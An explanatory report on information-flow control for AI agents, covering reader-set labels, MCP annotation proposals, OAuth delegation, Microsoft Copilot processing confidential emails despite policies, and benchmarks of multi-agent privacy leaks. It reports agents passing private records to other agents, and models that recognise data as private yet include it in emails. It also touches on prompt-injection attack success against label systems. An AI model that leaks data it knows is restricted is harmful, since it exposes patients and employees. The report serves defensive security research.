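An agent's reader set is the intersection of the reader sets of everything it has read, so it can only stay the same or shrink as the agent reads more. Suppose a hospital has 50 staff and each document is open to a random 80% of them. After ten documents, about five people on average could read everything the agent had seen (50 × 0.8¹⁰). After 20, the average would be below one. Real permissions overlap more than random ones, but an agent that works across many patients or projects could still be unable to send its answer to anyone except the user.

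Kravchenko and colleagues prove that once a recipient is blocked, the agent cannot unblock them by reading more data. An agent that opens Priya's email may therefore be unable to answer Marco for the rest of the session.

Researchers call this label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated it in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, using groups of agents that shared tasks of up to 20 tool calls. They measured the share of calls that involved a sensitive label and were therefore at risk of being blocked. When a task had four sensitive calls, routing messages through a central agent raised this share by about 5 percentage points compared with direct communication, because the central agent picked up labels from everything it passed on.

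Using more agents reduced label creep, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them, but some creep remained even in the best arrangement. The simulation used two sensitivity levels and no language models, so it shows how labels spread but not how many real tasks would fail.

One remedy is to do separate jobs in separate contexts. If a fresh session reads only Marco's email, its reply has the reader set {Alex, Marco}, so it can be sent. Kravchenko and colleagues' system, APPA, automates a version of this. It opens a temporary branch to read restricted material, and the main session's label doesn't change unless the branch returns something restricted. When APPA blocks a call, it lists permitted ways to continue.

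In tests on 20 office scenarios with GPT-5.6 Luna, APPA completed 88% of runs. It completed 56.5% without the branches and 35% without the suggested alternatives. No attack succeeded against any of these versions, so the extra features raised the completion rate without making the agent less secure in this test.

More precise tracking can also help. *Sightline* (2026) tries to identify which inputs contributed to a tool call and keeps only their labels. It removed more label creep than most methods it was compared with, and kept the labels in almost all attack cases. That may not be enough for a patient's record, because each missed contribution would remove a restriction that should have stayed.

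### Declassification

Sometimes it is right to share data with someone outside its reader set, such as when a doctor needs an outside specialist's opinion on a wound. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) defines declassification as a controlled exception that permits a specified release of sensitive information. A similar exception, endorsement, lets the system treat selected untrusted data as trusted.

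Declassification is safest when it covers a single action. In APPA, an approval applies to one exact tool call and leaves the data's label unchanged, so sending the passage to a second specialist would need another approval. *Agent libOS* (2026) similarly ties each release to exact content and one destination, but it cannot control what the recipient does next.

FIDES allows another kind of exception, based on how much information an answer can hold. A policy may let a yes-or-no answer through when it would block free text, because one bit leaves little room for a malicious instruction. This reasoning is good for preventing attacks but weak for protecting confidentiality, since a yes-or-no answer can still reveal whether a patient has HIV.

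### Approval fatigue

People who get too many requests for approval start accepting them without reading. Labels can reduce the number of requests, since the software needs to ask only when a call breaks the policy. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports how many approvals agents needed in the AgentDojo tasks they completed. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48. Adding labels cut this to 32, and using FIDES cut it to 19.

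Their own agent, Prudentia, also gives the planner information about the labels and policies so that it can avoid plans that would need approval. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about 19 approvals, compared with 37 for FIDES. The researchers assumed that people would approve the right calls and did not test whether anyone read the requests.

Prudentia reduces approvals by letting the user endorse an email as trusted once, instead of approving each of the ten jobs it might contain. But its policy for sending data, like Microsoft's sample, allows a message if either the context is trusted or the recipients are permitted. A user who endorses an email to confirm that it contains no malicious instructions may therefore also turn off the check on who receives the agent's later messages.

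Kolluri and colleagues left out a similar shortcut for declassification because whether to release private information depends so much on the situation. They prefer to ask about each call, so the wording of the question matters. Microsoft's sample policy lists the new readers by user ID, but a busy nurse probably wouldn't recognise a student's ID. A name and role would be much more useful.

### Wrong labels at the start

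If the first label is wrong, the software will enforce the wrong rule. Costa and colleagues inferred an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients. They point out that this set is too small if someone has shared the email more widely. It can also be too large. If Priya had copied Marco by mistake, the software would treat Marco as an authorised reader and let the agent send more of the same information.

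Missing labels can also expose data, because the Agent Framework treats unlabelled tool results as untrusted and public by default. Microsoft describes this default as secure, and it is for tools that reject untrusted data. But if a developer forgot to label a tool that reads patient records, the records would count as public, and a posting tool that checked only confidentiality would accept them. A hospital could guard against this by changing the default to "private".

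Asking a language model to write the missing reader sets would be risky, because models' lists of permitted roles often differed from a person's in Thornton and colleagues' test. Copying permissions from the system that already controls the records would be more reliable.

A policy can also be incomplete. In Kravchenko and colleagues' office scenarios, between 26% and 35% of attacks succeeded against two versions of FIDES. The researchers had set up both versions themselves, with policies that left out some of the scenarios' rules, such as exactly who could receive a document. The result is limited evidence about FIDES in general, but it shows how much a label system depends on someone writing down the right rules.

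### Applying reader sets to the wound-care guide

This method suits the patient's passage well because the hospital already has a list of the care team, and its record system can attach a reference to that list when the assistant retrieves the passage. If the rest of the guide comes from a public textbook, only the care team may read the combined guide, because only they are permitted to read both sources. The table shows how a policy that always checks recipients would treat the passage, and what the adults-only rule would require for the pictures.

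| Action | Patient's passage | Graphic pictures |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant sends details from the record to an outside image generator | Stop, unless the hospital has authorised that company | No pictures exist yet |
| The nurse has the assistant send the guide to a doctor on the care team | Allow | Allow if the system has confirmed that the doctor is an adult |
| The nurse has it post the guide in a channel for the whole ward | Stop, or ask someone who can authorise the release | Allow if every member is a confirmed adult |
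| The nurse has it create an open link | Stop | Stop, because anyone could open it |

Applying the last row would have prevented both leaks in the original example, because the 15-year-old and the outside agent would have had no link to open. The system should look up the current care team each time, just as it should make a fresh check on a shared link.

The software must also work out what label a call would produce before allowing it. Kravchenko and colleagues describe a tool that reads a confidential file and emails it in a single call. If the software checks only what the agent has already read, it will allow the call and detect the problem only after the email has been sent. A hospital tool that fetched a record and created a link in one step would cause the same problem.

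None of this helps if the nurse copies the passage into a personal email by hand, because the agent makes no tool call for the software to check.

The adults-only rule fits a list less well because nobody can name every adult. A label can contain a condition instead, such as "age 18 or over". Combining this condition with the care-team rule would limit the complete guide to adults on the care team.

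Labels pass from sources to outputs, but an image generator can add gore that was not in the source. For example, the assistant can write an image request from a textbook page that anyone may read, and the generator can return a gory picture. That picture would inherit the label "everyone", so a classifier has to examine each new picture and add the adults-only label where necessary.

Propagation can also restrict too much. If the assistant wrote the image request with the patient's record in its context, even a generic picture would be limited to the care team. A plain sentence describing a graphic picture would stay adults-only, although the sentence might be fine for a teenager. Because the rule on gore is content-based, the software can safely classify the new sentence and drop the old label. It can't do the same for the patient's details, which fall under a source-based rule.

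The destination must then supply an age. A Teams member list contains user IDs, which show who is on a care team but not who is an adult. If a classifier caught 95% of graphic pictures (an invented figure) and the age check mistook 12% of minors for adults, as ChatGPT's reportedly once did, minors would get about 16% of the graphic pictures even if the label software worked perfectly (1 − 0.95 × 0.88, assuming independent errors). When the age is unknown, the safer choice is to send the guide without its graphic pictures.

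## Do tool protocols and workplace software obey audience labels?

Software that checks audience labels depends on other tools to send and accept them. A hospital's record system has to send a passage from a patient's record with the rule that limits it to the care team, and the tool that creates links has to accept a rule about who may open them. These tools often come from different companies, so they need a common format, which for many agents is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In MCP, the part of an AI application that calls tools is the client, and the program that offers the tools is the server.

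### What MCP messages can carry

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) schema has an `audience` field, but it accepts only the values "user" and "assistant", so it can't specify an age or a permission. A server can attach the field to text, pictures, sound or files to indicate whether they are for the person, the model or both. A picture marked "user" is for anyone using the client, whether that is a nurse or a 15-year-old.

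In a November roadmap, Model Context Protocol (2026) reports that most implementers haven't adopted the audience and priority annotations and may not know what they are for. The maintainers will consider deprecating the annotations if they aren't useful.

Other parts of an MCP message come closer in some respects:

| Field | What it holds | Why it can't replace an audience label |
|---|---|---|
| `cacheScope` | "Public" or "private" | It controls the reuse of stored copies, and tool-call results don't have it |
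| `clientInfo` | The name and version of the calling software | The client reports it, and MCP doesn't verify it |
| Tool annotations | Four yes-or-no hints about a tool | They describe what the tool does, and nothing about who may see its results |
| `_meta` | Almost any extra data | Only software written for a particular entry will act on it |

The Model Context Protocol's `cacheScope` field comes closest to an enforceable audience rule. If a server marks a result "private", software must not save it and reuse it for someone with different access rights. *Key Changes* (2026), the protocol's changelog for the July release, requires the field on lists of tools and on the contents of stored resources. If the hospital's assistant fetched the patient's history with a tool call, the history would not carry this marking.

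The hospital could put its own rule in `_meta`, under a name such as `org.examplehospital/readers`, much as Microsoft's prototype does with reader sets. This would work between the hospital's own programs, but a client bought from another company would receive the entry and ignore it.

### Hints and contracts

MCP has had tool annotations since March 2025. A server can use them to indicate whether a tool only reads data, might destroy something, can be called repeatedly without harm, or interacts with the outside world. If the server omits them, the client is supposed to assume the riskiest answer for each.

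The specification calls the annotations hints because each server writes its own and could label a tool that deletes files as read-only. Clients must therefore treat annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server. In a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog, the maintainers recall that Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use information it couldn't trust. The compromise was to let each client decide how much weight to give a hint.

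One question in the same post is whether any new annotation is "a hint or a contract". A hint informs a decision and is still useful if some servers get it wrong, while a contract has to be true for the system to work. The maintainers want contracts in the software that controls access or runs the tools, because a yes-or-no field in a tool's description can't guarantee anything.

By this test, "care team only" is a contract. It can still be partly useful as a hint, because wrongly adding a restriction is less harmful than wrongly removing one. If an unknown server marks a public leaflet "care team only", the agent asks an unnecessary question, but if the server marks a patient's record "public", the record may leak. A careful client could accept labels from unknown servers only when they add a restriction, though a hostile server could then stall the agent by marking everything confidential.

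Existing clients use the hints for other purposes. *MCP Tool Annotations* (Dumbris, 2026) reports that Claude Code runs read-only tools in parallel, ChatGPT's developer mode labels each tool "READ" or "WRITE", and VS Code's Copilot doesn't ask for confirmation before running read-only tools. GitHub's server has a mode that hides every tool that isn't read-only, and about 17% of its users turn it on.

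These uses make sense for preventing damage, but they can work against confidentiality. A tool that fetches patient records is correctly labeled read-only, so VS Code would run it without asking the user. But the tool brings the patient's history into the model's context, and the agent may include it in something it sends later.

The maintainers also want annotations to help clients notice dangerous combinations of tools. They cite the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The GitHub attack in the previous section needed all three. The wound-care guide leaks without exposure to untrusted content, so a client that intervened only when all three were present would let the nurse's link through.

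### The trust and sensitivity proposal

A draft addition to MCP would label the data itself. Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI wrote it as SEP-1913 (the letters stand for Specification Enhancement Proposal). A summary by Morrow, who posts as SamMorrowDrums (2025), in *SEP-1862*, lists five fields that a server could attach to a result:

- `sensitiveHint`, for sensitive data.
- `privateHint`, for private data.
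- `openWorldHint`, for material from outside sources.
- `maliciousActivityHint`, for signs of an attack.
- `attribution`, for where the data came from.

A server could label each item in a list of search results separately. Clients could also label their requests, for example to mark a prompt for an outside image generator as drawing on private data. But the generator would receive the label along with the prompt, so the client would still need to check before sending it.

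Dumbris describes how the labels would combine as an agent works. Sensitivity can rise during a session but never fall. A yes-or-no hint stays "yes" once any source has set it. Attributions accumulate. Suppose the hospital's assistant reads the patient's record and then a public web page about dressings:

| | Sensitivity | Private | Open world | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's record | High | Yes | No | Record system |
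| Public web page | Low | No | Yes | Website |
| Session after reading both | High | Yes | Yes | Record system and website |

A client could then refuse to send anything from this session to a tool that reaches the outside world. That rule would stop the open link, but the assistant could still post the passage in a channel for the whole ward, because the hospital's own chat tool is not an outside tool. Like the levels in Microsoft's scheme, "private" can't distinguish one care team from another.

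The attribution field might fill part of this gap. If it identified the exact record, the client could check the record system before each transfer to see who may read that record. None of the five fields obviously fits the adults-only rule, since an invented picture of a wound is neither private nor an attack.

The rules also have to work without a continuous connection. The July release removed sessions from the protocol, and each request now carries its own metadata. If a server needed the privacy label from earlier data, the client would probably have to repeat that label with each call.

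Kapil Sharma of Microsoft has written a trial version in Python. The submission, *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK* by kapil8811, includes a module that combines labels, another that applies a policy, and a mock clinic with eight labelled tools. Its data categories include financial records, credentials and information covered by HIPAA. A HIPAA category would mark the patient's passage as needing careful handling, but the client would still need the names of the care team. As of April 2026, the project had not yet accepted the code.

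SEP-1913 is not part of MCP. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, from April, lists it as a draft and leaves open whether results should have annotations at all. Model Context Protocol's *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)*, an index from May, defines a draft as a proposal that has a sponsor and is under informal review. SEP-1913 is not among the index's 36 accepted or final proposals, and the July release did not include it either.

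The next release is due on March 30, 2027, and proposals must be final about two and a half months earlier. An older proposal like SEP-1913 needs the backing of a working group or the core maintainers before its next formal review, and it isn't among the priorities in the November roadmap. Unless it has advanced a long way since the spring, it will probably miss that release.

### Clearances

A richer labelling model could express both rules for the wound-care guide. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026), a paper on the security of MCP tools, each item *x* has a set of labels ℓ(x), and each destination *d* has a set of clearances c(d). The item may go to the destination only if

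ℓ(x) ⊆ c(d)

which means that the destination is cleared for every label on the item. When software combines several items, the result gets all their labels.

Suppose the patient's passage has the label "team", the graphic pictures have the label "adult", and the general text has none. Each reader may then see the following parts:

| Reader | Clearances | Parts of the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse on the care team | {team, adult} | Text, pictures and passage |
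| Nurse on another ward | {adult} | Text and pictures |
| 15-year-old | None | Text |

As with the condition "age 18 or over" in the previous section, nobody has to list every adult.

The paper's software enforces the rule regardless of which version of a tool is running, so the rule doesn't rely on the tool's description of itself. It also covers data that tools save between calls. A saved entry takes on the labels of everything its writer had access to. It also takes on the clearances of any outside computer whose reply reached the writer, presumably because the reply might contain anything that computer was allowed to receive.

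Someone still has to supply the labels and clearances, and MCP has no standard place for a clearance. In *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, Metere (2026) notes that an MCP application reads a server's own list of tools and starts calling them, with no information about how sensitive the data it sends there is allowed to be. Metere's company, Enclawed, needed its agent to use Google's Gmail, Calendar and Drive servers safely, and the paper proposes an MCP extension for deciding which servers to admit.

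In MCP, though, the destination is normally a program. The hospital might clear a link-sharing service to store the passage, and the service might then show it to anyone who has the link. Under the strictest-member rule, the safe clearance for an open link is that of the least trusted person who could open it.

### On whose behalf an agent acts

The record system has to identify the caller before it releases the passage. MCP's sign-in process is designed for a person to approve access in a web browser, but callers are increasingly agents running in the cloud for users who aren't present, according to an August 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog. Many existing servers use a pasted API key or a long-lived token instead. If the whole hospital shared one key, the record system couldn't distinguish the nurse's request from a receptionist's.

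OAuth, the standard behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens, has an extension for this problem called token exchange, or RFC 8693. A token is a small piece of data, usually signed, that a program presents to get access. For the nurse's request, the exchange would work like this:

1. The nurse signs in, and the assistant receives a token that represents the nurse.
2. The assistant sends this token to the hospital's authorisation server, along with a second token that identifies the assistant itself. It asks for access to the record system.
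3. The authorisation server checks whether this assistant may act for this nurse. If so, it issues a new token that names the nurse as the subject and the assistant as the actor. It can limit the token to reading records and make it expire within minutes.
4. The record system checks the new token, looks up whether the nurse is on the patient's care team, and returns the passage or refuses.

The standard also allows impersonation, in which the new token names only the nurse. The record system then can't distinguish the assistant's requests from the nurse's own. A token that names both the nurse and the assistant is better for an audience rule, because a hospital may want to let a nurse read a record but forbid an AI system to process it.

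MCP's maintainers plan to build on token exchange, but the November roadmap describes the working group on agent identity as still forming. The group will work on token exchange and on ways for cloud programs to prove their identity and for a company's sign-in system to confirm an employee's identity to an outside server. It will also finish a method that ties a token to a secret key, so that a stolen token can't be used without the key. The maintainers are discussing a signal that a person is present, which would distinguish a nurse at a keyboard from an unattended agent but wouldn't include the person's age.

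The permissions in a token can also be too broad. SamMorrowDrums wanted GitHub's server to open public repositories without special permission and request it only when an agent needed a private one. With one permission per tool, the server had to request access to everything from the start. A hospital token that allowed "read records" would also be too broad if the record system didn't check permission for each patient.

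Even an ideal token identifies only the people and programs behind a request. It is evidence that the hospital's server recognised the nurse and let the assistant act on their behalf for a limited time. It contains nothing about the 15-year-old who opens the link that evening, when the token has expired but the passage is still on the page.

A link page that checked access each time it was opened could require such a token from every visitor. The record system would still have to send the care-team rule with the passage, which it is well placed to do because it has just looked up the care team to check the nurse.

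OAuth tokens also have an "audience" field, but it names the server that should accept the token, which in this example is the record system. A developer could therefore fill in the audience fields of both an MCP message and an OAuth token correctly without recording who may read the patient's history.

### The Copilot label fault

Audience labels should be easier to enforce in workplace software than in MCP, since one company can write the labels, the policy and the program that reads the data. Microsoft 365 lets organisations label emails as confidential and set policies meant to keep its AI assistant, Copilot, from processing them. In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised some of these emails despite the policies.

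ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports that the fault first came to light on January 21 and that Microsoft tracked it as CW1226324. Microsoft told affected customers that a "code issue" had let Copilot pick up messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels and the policies in place. By the time ITPro covered the case in February, Microsoft had sent a "configuration update" to customers worldwide. Microsoft did not explain the error in the code, and ITPro does not say how many customers were affected.

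Microsoft defended itself by saying that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". According to its spokesperson, the user had written the emails, and they were stored in that user's own folders in desktop Outlook. The access controls still worked, so a stranger could not have used Copilot to open them.

That is a reasonable answer to the charge that Copilot showed people one another's confidential mail. But these organisations had set a rule about a different recipient. In the notation of the first section, with *e* for the email and *s* for ordinary office use:

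f(e, author, s) = allow

f(e, Copilot, s) = forbid

Microsoft's defence concerns the first line, but the fault broke the second. Microsoft partly accepted this, since it also said that Copilot is designed to exclude protected content and had not behaved as intended.

An organisation can have good reasons to keep a tool away from text that the tool's user is allowed to read. Suppose a nurse writes a confidential email about a patient and later asks Copilot for a summary of the week to post in the ward's channel. The nurse is allowed to read every email it summarises, but the rest of the ward isn't. If the summary doesn't inherit the email's label, the nurse has no warning that one sentence came from a confidential message. Blocking Copilot from reading the email prevents this. Nobody has reported such a leak from the Copilot fault, but the excluded-tool rule exists to prevent leaks of this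 kind.

If the reader set listed only people, the software would not detect the violation, because the nurse is on the list and receives the summary. The software has to treat the tool as a recipient with its own clearance. Under the model in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, the email would be labeled "confidential" and Copilot would lack clearance for that label, so the transfer would fail regardless of what the nurse was allowed to read.

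In the Copilot case, the emails were labelled and administrators had set the policy, but the software failed to apply it in two folders, much as X's limits on Grok failed to cover the separate app. The case also involved no stripped metadata, outside company or attacker. The remedy is also similar, a single check that every request for content must pass. Microsoft hasn't disclosed whether Copilot has one.

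The statement doesn't establish which Microsoft applications obey the labels today. It covers only Copilot Chat and mail from Outlook on the desktop, so an administrator can't infer that Copilot in Word or Teams, or on a phone, applies the same exclusion.

Administrators could find out by testing each application with each place where it looks for content. They would put a labelled and an unlabelled message in every folder, each containing a different made-up phrase, then ask Copilot about each phrase from an account that is allowed to read the messages. They would need the unlabelled messages because a failure to find a labelled one might only mean that the search had missed it. Five applications and six storage locations would take 60 questions, which administrators would have to repeat after major updates. Testing only the inbox would probably have missed the fault in January.

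## What happens when one agent passes material to another?

Many AI products divide a job among several agents. A hospital's assistant might use one agent to search patient records, another to write the wound-care guide and a third to publish it. The hospital could let the records agent read a patient's history but bar the publishing agent from receiving it.

This rule can fail without an attacker. The records agent asks the writing agent for a guide and includes the whole history as background. The writing agent then sends its draft and notes to the publishing agent. Each agent has permission to contact the next, and the software connecting them usually doesn't inspect messages between parts of the same product. The hospital allowed the records agent to read the history but not to forward it, and the message doesn't include that limit.

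### Seven channels

El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, describe a real case of this kind. A scheduling agent returned a harmless appointment confirmation, but its message to a verification agent contained the patient's complete medical record. Their benchmark can monitor seven channels through which data leaves an agent:

| Channel | What it carries | Share of runs that leaked |
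|---|---|---|
| Final output | The answer to the user | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | Requests, background and results | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | Notes that other agents can read later | 46.7% |
| Tool inputs | Data sent to other software | 62–86%, depending on the model, in a smaller test |
| Logs | Records of the agents' reasoning and actions | Above 60% for every model, in the same smaller test |
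| Tool outputs | Data that other software returns | No large test |
| Files | Documents and records that the agents create | No large test |

The main test covered the first three channels. It used five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 1,000 invented scenarios set in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. The researchers ran each scenario once with a single agent and once with two, a coordinator and a worker, and got 4,979 usable pairs of runs. A typical scenario contained 29 private facts, and the task needed three of them. The researchers counted a channel as leaking if any of the other facts appeared in it.

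Dividing the work between two agents reduced leaks in the final answer from 43.2% of runs to 27.2%. But the agents' messages to each other leaked much more often, so 68.9% of the two-agent runs had a leak somewhere.

In 2,076 runs, or 41.7%, the final answer was clean although a message or the shared memory had leaked. That percentage is of all runs, including those with no leak, although El Yagoubi and colleagues write that audits of final outputs miss 41.7% of violations. An audit of the final answer alone would have missed about 61% of the runs that leaked somewhere (41.7 ÷ 68.9).

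Half the scenarios had no attacker, and messages between agents still leaked in 69.3% of those runs, so attacks don't explain these results. In a separate test of four popular agent frameworks, also without attacks, the rate was 28 to 35%. The paper attributes the difference to attacks, but its main results rule this out, so the choice of scenarios and software probably matters a great deal. The model matters too, since messages leaked in 28.1% of runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 96.2% with Mistral Large. All five models tested are now about two years old.

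The benchmark counts any unnecessary sharing as a leak, even between two agents that the same hospital runs. El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish this from a breach of confidentiality, and most of these leaks did not expose private data to a stranger. Unnecessary copies still make a breach more likely, since other people may be able to read the logs or the shared memory.

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing an audience-dependent rule. In its 265 scenarios, several employees share one agent system, and each fact has a list of the people who may see it. For example, the personnel department is allowed to know that someone has a medical appointment at 10, but a colleague arranging a meeting needs to know only that the person is busy. An agent could complete every task without breaking the rules, but even recent models did not reliably do so.

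The agents passed on forbidden facts more often when the facts looked relevant to the task. Giving the agents memory made them better at leaving out facts that a task didn't need, but they also exposed more facts to the wrong employees. Agents can therefore get better at following a rule about the task while getting worse at following a rule about the audience.

### Models that recognise private data and send it anyway

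A model can leak information that it recognises as private. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy in Action*, tested this on 493 cases. The model correctly classified private information as sensitive 98.0% of the time when asked directly, but it leaked private details in 33.1% of cases when it had to carry out the task, for example by writing an email. It did so even though it had been instructed to be discreet. Its written reasoning rarely mentioned privacy and dealt almost entirely with finishing the task.

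Their remedy, PrivacyChecker, makes the model consider privacy just before it acts:

1. The model lists each flow of information that the task would involve, using the five parameters of contextual integrity.
2. It decides whether each flow is appropriate and gives a short reason.
3. It writes the message, leaving out or generalising whatever it rejected.

With PrivacyChecker, GPT-4o's leak rate fell from 33.1% to 8.3%, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 36.1% to 7.3%. GPT-4o's average helpfulness score also fell, from 2.69 to 2.45 out of 3. Wang and colleagues consider this a minor loss. But Gupta and colleagues tested PrivacyChecker along with other defences and found that every defence made the agents less useful.

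Of the 36 leaks that remained with DeepSeek-R1, 18 occurred because the model wrongly judged the flow to be acceptable. In another 11, it judged correctly but included the information anyway. It overlooked the flow in three, and the other four came from unreliable scoring. Software outside the model could have stopped the 11 by enforcing the model's own decision, but a better understanding of privacy would not have.

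Static tests may also underestimate the problem. When the researchers connected OpenAI's o3 to working email and note-taking tools, its leak rate without PrivacyChecker rose from 17.4% to 26.3%. Failed and repeated tool calls left the model with public and confidential material mixed together. PrivacyChecker cut the rate to between 5.3% and 8.7%, depending on where the developers installed it. Tasks that combined three tools were harder, and 16.7% of them still leaked in a setup with two communicating agents, though there were only 36 such tasks.

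### The cost of redacting everything

A filter on the final answer has no effect on what agents send one another. In AgentLeak's comparison of defences, such a filter cut the leak rate in the final output from 48% to 1% but left the rate between agents at 31%. Telling the agents to respect privacy cut the rate to 19% in the final output and 29% between agents.

El Yagoubi and colleagues then built a program that removed private data from messages and shared memory as well. Across 120 scenarios, internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, and task completion fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. In most of the newly failed tasks, the agents had a legitimate reason to share data. In 50 scenarios chosen to test this trade-off, agents that could not share any sensitive data completed only 35 to 65% of tasks.

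Blanket redaction treats every recipient alike. It would keep the patient's history from the hospital's publishing agent, but also from an agent preparing treatment notes for the care team.

### How adding agents changes who receives the data

Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, studied what happens when a developer adds agents to a system without giving the new ones permission to see private data. They took 485 multi-agent scenarios from AgentLeak, so their results are not independent evidence about a wider range of tasks. They ran the scenarios in three arrangements, at several sizes:

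| Arrangement | Who exchanges messages | Scenarios in which private data reached an added agent |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator and one worker | The original two agents | 0% |
| Coordinator and six workers | Each worker with the coordinator | 35.3% |
| Four, seven or ten equals | Every agent with every other | 44.1–45.6% |
| Hierarchy of seven | A lead agent, two deputies and four workers | 49.9% |

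These figures are for runs without an attacker. In the hierarchy, the rate reached 52.2% with the strongest attacker, which is the top of the paper's headline range of 0% to 52.2%. The bottom is zero by definition, because a system with only its original two agents has no added agent to receive anything. Adding agents mostly changed who received the data, while the share of scenarios with any leak stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%.

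The system of four equal agents leaked slightly more often than the system of ten, so more agents did not always mean more exposure. The choice of framework mattered far more. With the same model and scenarios, leakage ranged from 0.29% in Google's Agent Development Kit to 43.38% in Microsoft's AutoGen. A low rate doesn't always indicate good protection. LlamaIndex, another framework, rarely leaked, but it reproduced the correct value in only 36% of the cases the researchers could check.

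The execution traces suggest one reason for such differences. In LangGraph, the framework used for the table above, agents can read a shared record of earlier work, whereas in AutoGen an agent has to repeat a fact in a new message to pass it on. When all the added agents in the hierarchy were at least two steps from the data, private data reached an added agent in 2.8% of AutoGen runs and 60.3% of LangGraph runs. A developer who drew the same diagram of agents for both systems would miss this difference.

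Private data also spread through ordinary double-checking, when one agent asked another to confirm a particular value. These exchanges disclosed the value 25.9% of the time, compared with less than 3% for other kinds of message. A hospital could reduce this risk by having a program compare the two values and return only "match" or "no match" to an agent with permission to ask.

### Detect, decide, transform

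Ogundoyin and Ikram's defence, RECONS, examines material before it reaches the next agent, tool or memory store:

1. **Detect.** Pattern-matching software looks for items such as phone numbers and names, and a language model looks for private facts in ordinary sentences.
2. **Decide.** A policy determines whether this recipient may have this fact. If so, RECONS leaves it alone.
3. **Transform.** If not, RECONS changes the fact in a way that suits its type. It encrypts an account number into another number of much the same format, replaces a name with a consistent pseudonym, and rewrites a sensitive sentence. If these methods fail, it deletes the material.

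The second step needs a named recipient, and only messages between agents and reads from shared memory have one. For the other channels, RECONS uses a general rule for each kind of fact instead.

The researchers developed RECONS on 80 scenarios and tested it on the other 405. Residual disclosure is the share of forbidden appearances of private data that an unauthorised recipient could still read:

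| Method | Residual disclosure | Authorised disclosures kept |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 96.7% | See below |
| Presidio, an open-source redaction tool | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Blanket redaction | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |

RECONS hid almost as much as blanket redaction did and kept far more of what the agents were allowed to share. The figure for what it kept comes from only 303 authorised disclosures in 10 scenarios. The paper also reports that a system with no protection kept 0% of those disclosures, which can't be right, because such a system removes nothing.

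Later in the paper, the researchers replaced the check on each recipient with a fixed list of facts that any agent could share. This version kept 100% of the authorised disclosures and left 29.81% of the forbidden ones. Most of the advantage over blanket redaction therefore came from having a list of permitted facts at all. Checking the recipient reduced the remaining forbidden disclosures by only about half a percentage point, perhaps because so few facts in these scenarios were permitted for one agent and forbidden for another. In the wound-care guide, the problem arises entirely from that difference between recipients.

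Of the 10,116 remaining disclosures, 9,657 (95.5%) involved data that RECONS had never detected. Another 452 had no identifiable recipient, and the detector still flagged the other seven as disclosures after RECONS had changed them. Residual disclosure was 17.6% for names and similar facts but 55.7% for facts that depend on context, such as a diagnosis or an internal note. The patient's passage in the guide belongs to the second group.

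Label-based systems such as FIDES don't depend on detection, but they also block harmless messages. A hospital could combine the two methods by using labels to identify messages that might contain a patient's data and a detector to look for parts that are safe to send. If the detector was unsure, the software would keep the label's restriction, so it would no longer send a missed fact by default.

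Hiding data early and restoring it late also helps. In *BodhiPromptShield*, Ma, Wu and Yan (2026) replaced private values with placeholders before an agent started work. When their software restored the real values during planning, 51.0% were readable in the material passed to later stages, compared with 1.6% when it waited until the step authorised to use them. But people who read the protected text could still infer 24 to 53% of the private facts, so hiding exact names and numbers doesn't necessarily hide what happened to a patient.

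### Judging the whole path before release

RECONS decides about one transfer at a time. Wu and colleagues propose Task-Graph Contextual Integrity, which considers the whole planned route before an agent receives anything. It covers three kinds of violation:

- A **direct** violation gives a fact to an agent that should not have it.
- A **cumulative** violation gives an agent a fact that is harmless alone but revealing in combination with what the agent already has.
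- A **transitive** violation starts with a proper transfer, after which the fact travels on to an agent that should not have it.

The system represents the job as a graph, in which each arrow is a planned transfer from one agent to another. In the notation of the first section, it approves a route for content *c* only if

f(c, rᵢ, sᵢ) = allow for every recipient rᵢ on the route

where the setting sᵢ includes the recipient's task and everything it has already received. This is the strictest-member rule for group chats, applied to a chain of agents instead of a group of people. A separate language model judges each transfer.

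Three agents are arranging a patient's next appointment. A ward agent plans the care, a booking agent finds a time and a nurse, and a transport company's agent orders the taxi. Material is meant to pass from the ward agent to the booking agent, then to the transport agent. All three are allowed to have the appointment time. Only the ward and booking agents are allowed to know that the patient needs a wound specialist, and only the ward agent is allowed to have the full wound history.

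Wu and colleagues offer two ways to enforce these rules. Full-Scope mode releases a fact only if every agent further along the route is allowed to have it. Auto-Region mode releases the fact as far along the route as the rules allow, then removes it from messages beyond that point.

| Fact | Who receives it in Full-Scope mode | Who receives it in Auto-Region mode |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment time | All three agents | All three agents |
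| Need for a wound specialist | Nobody | Ward and booking agents |
| Full wound history | Nobody | Ward agent |

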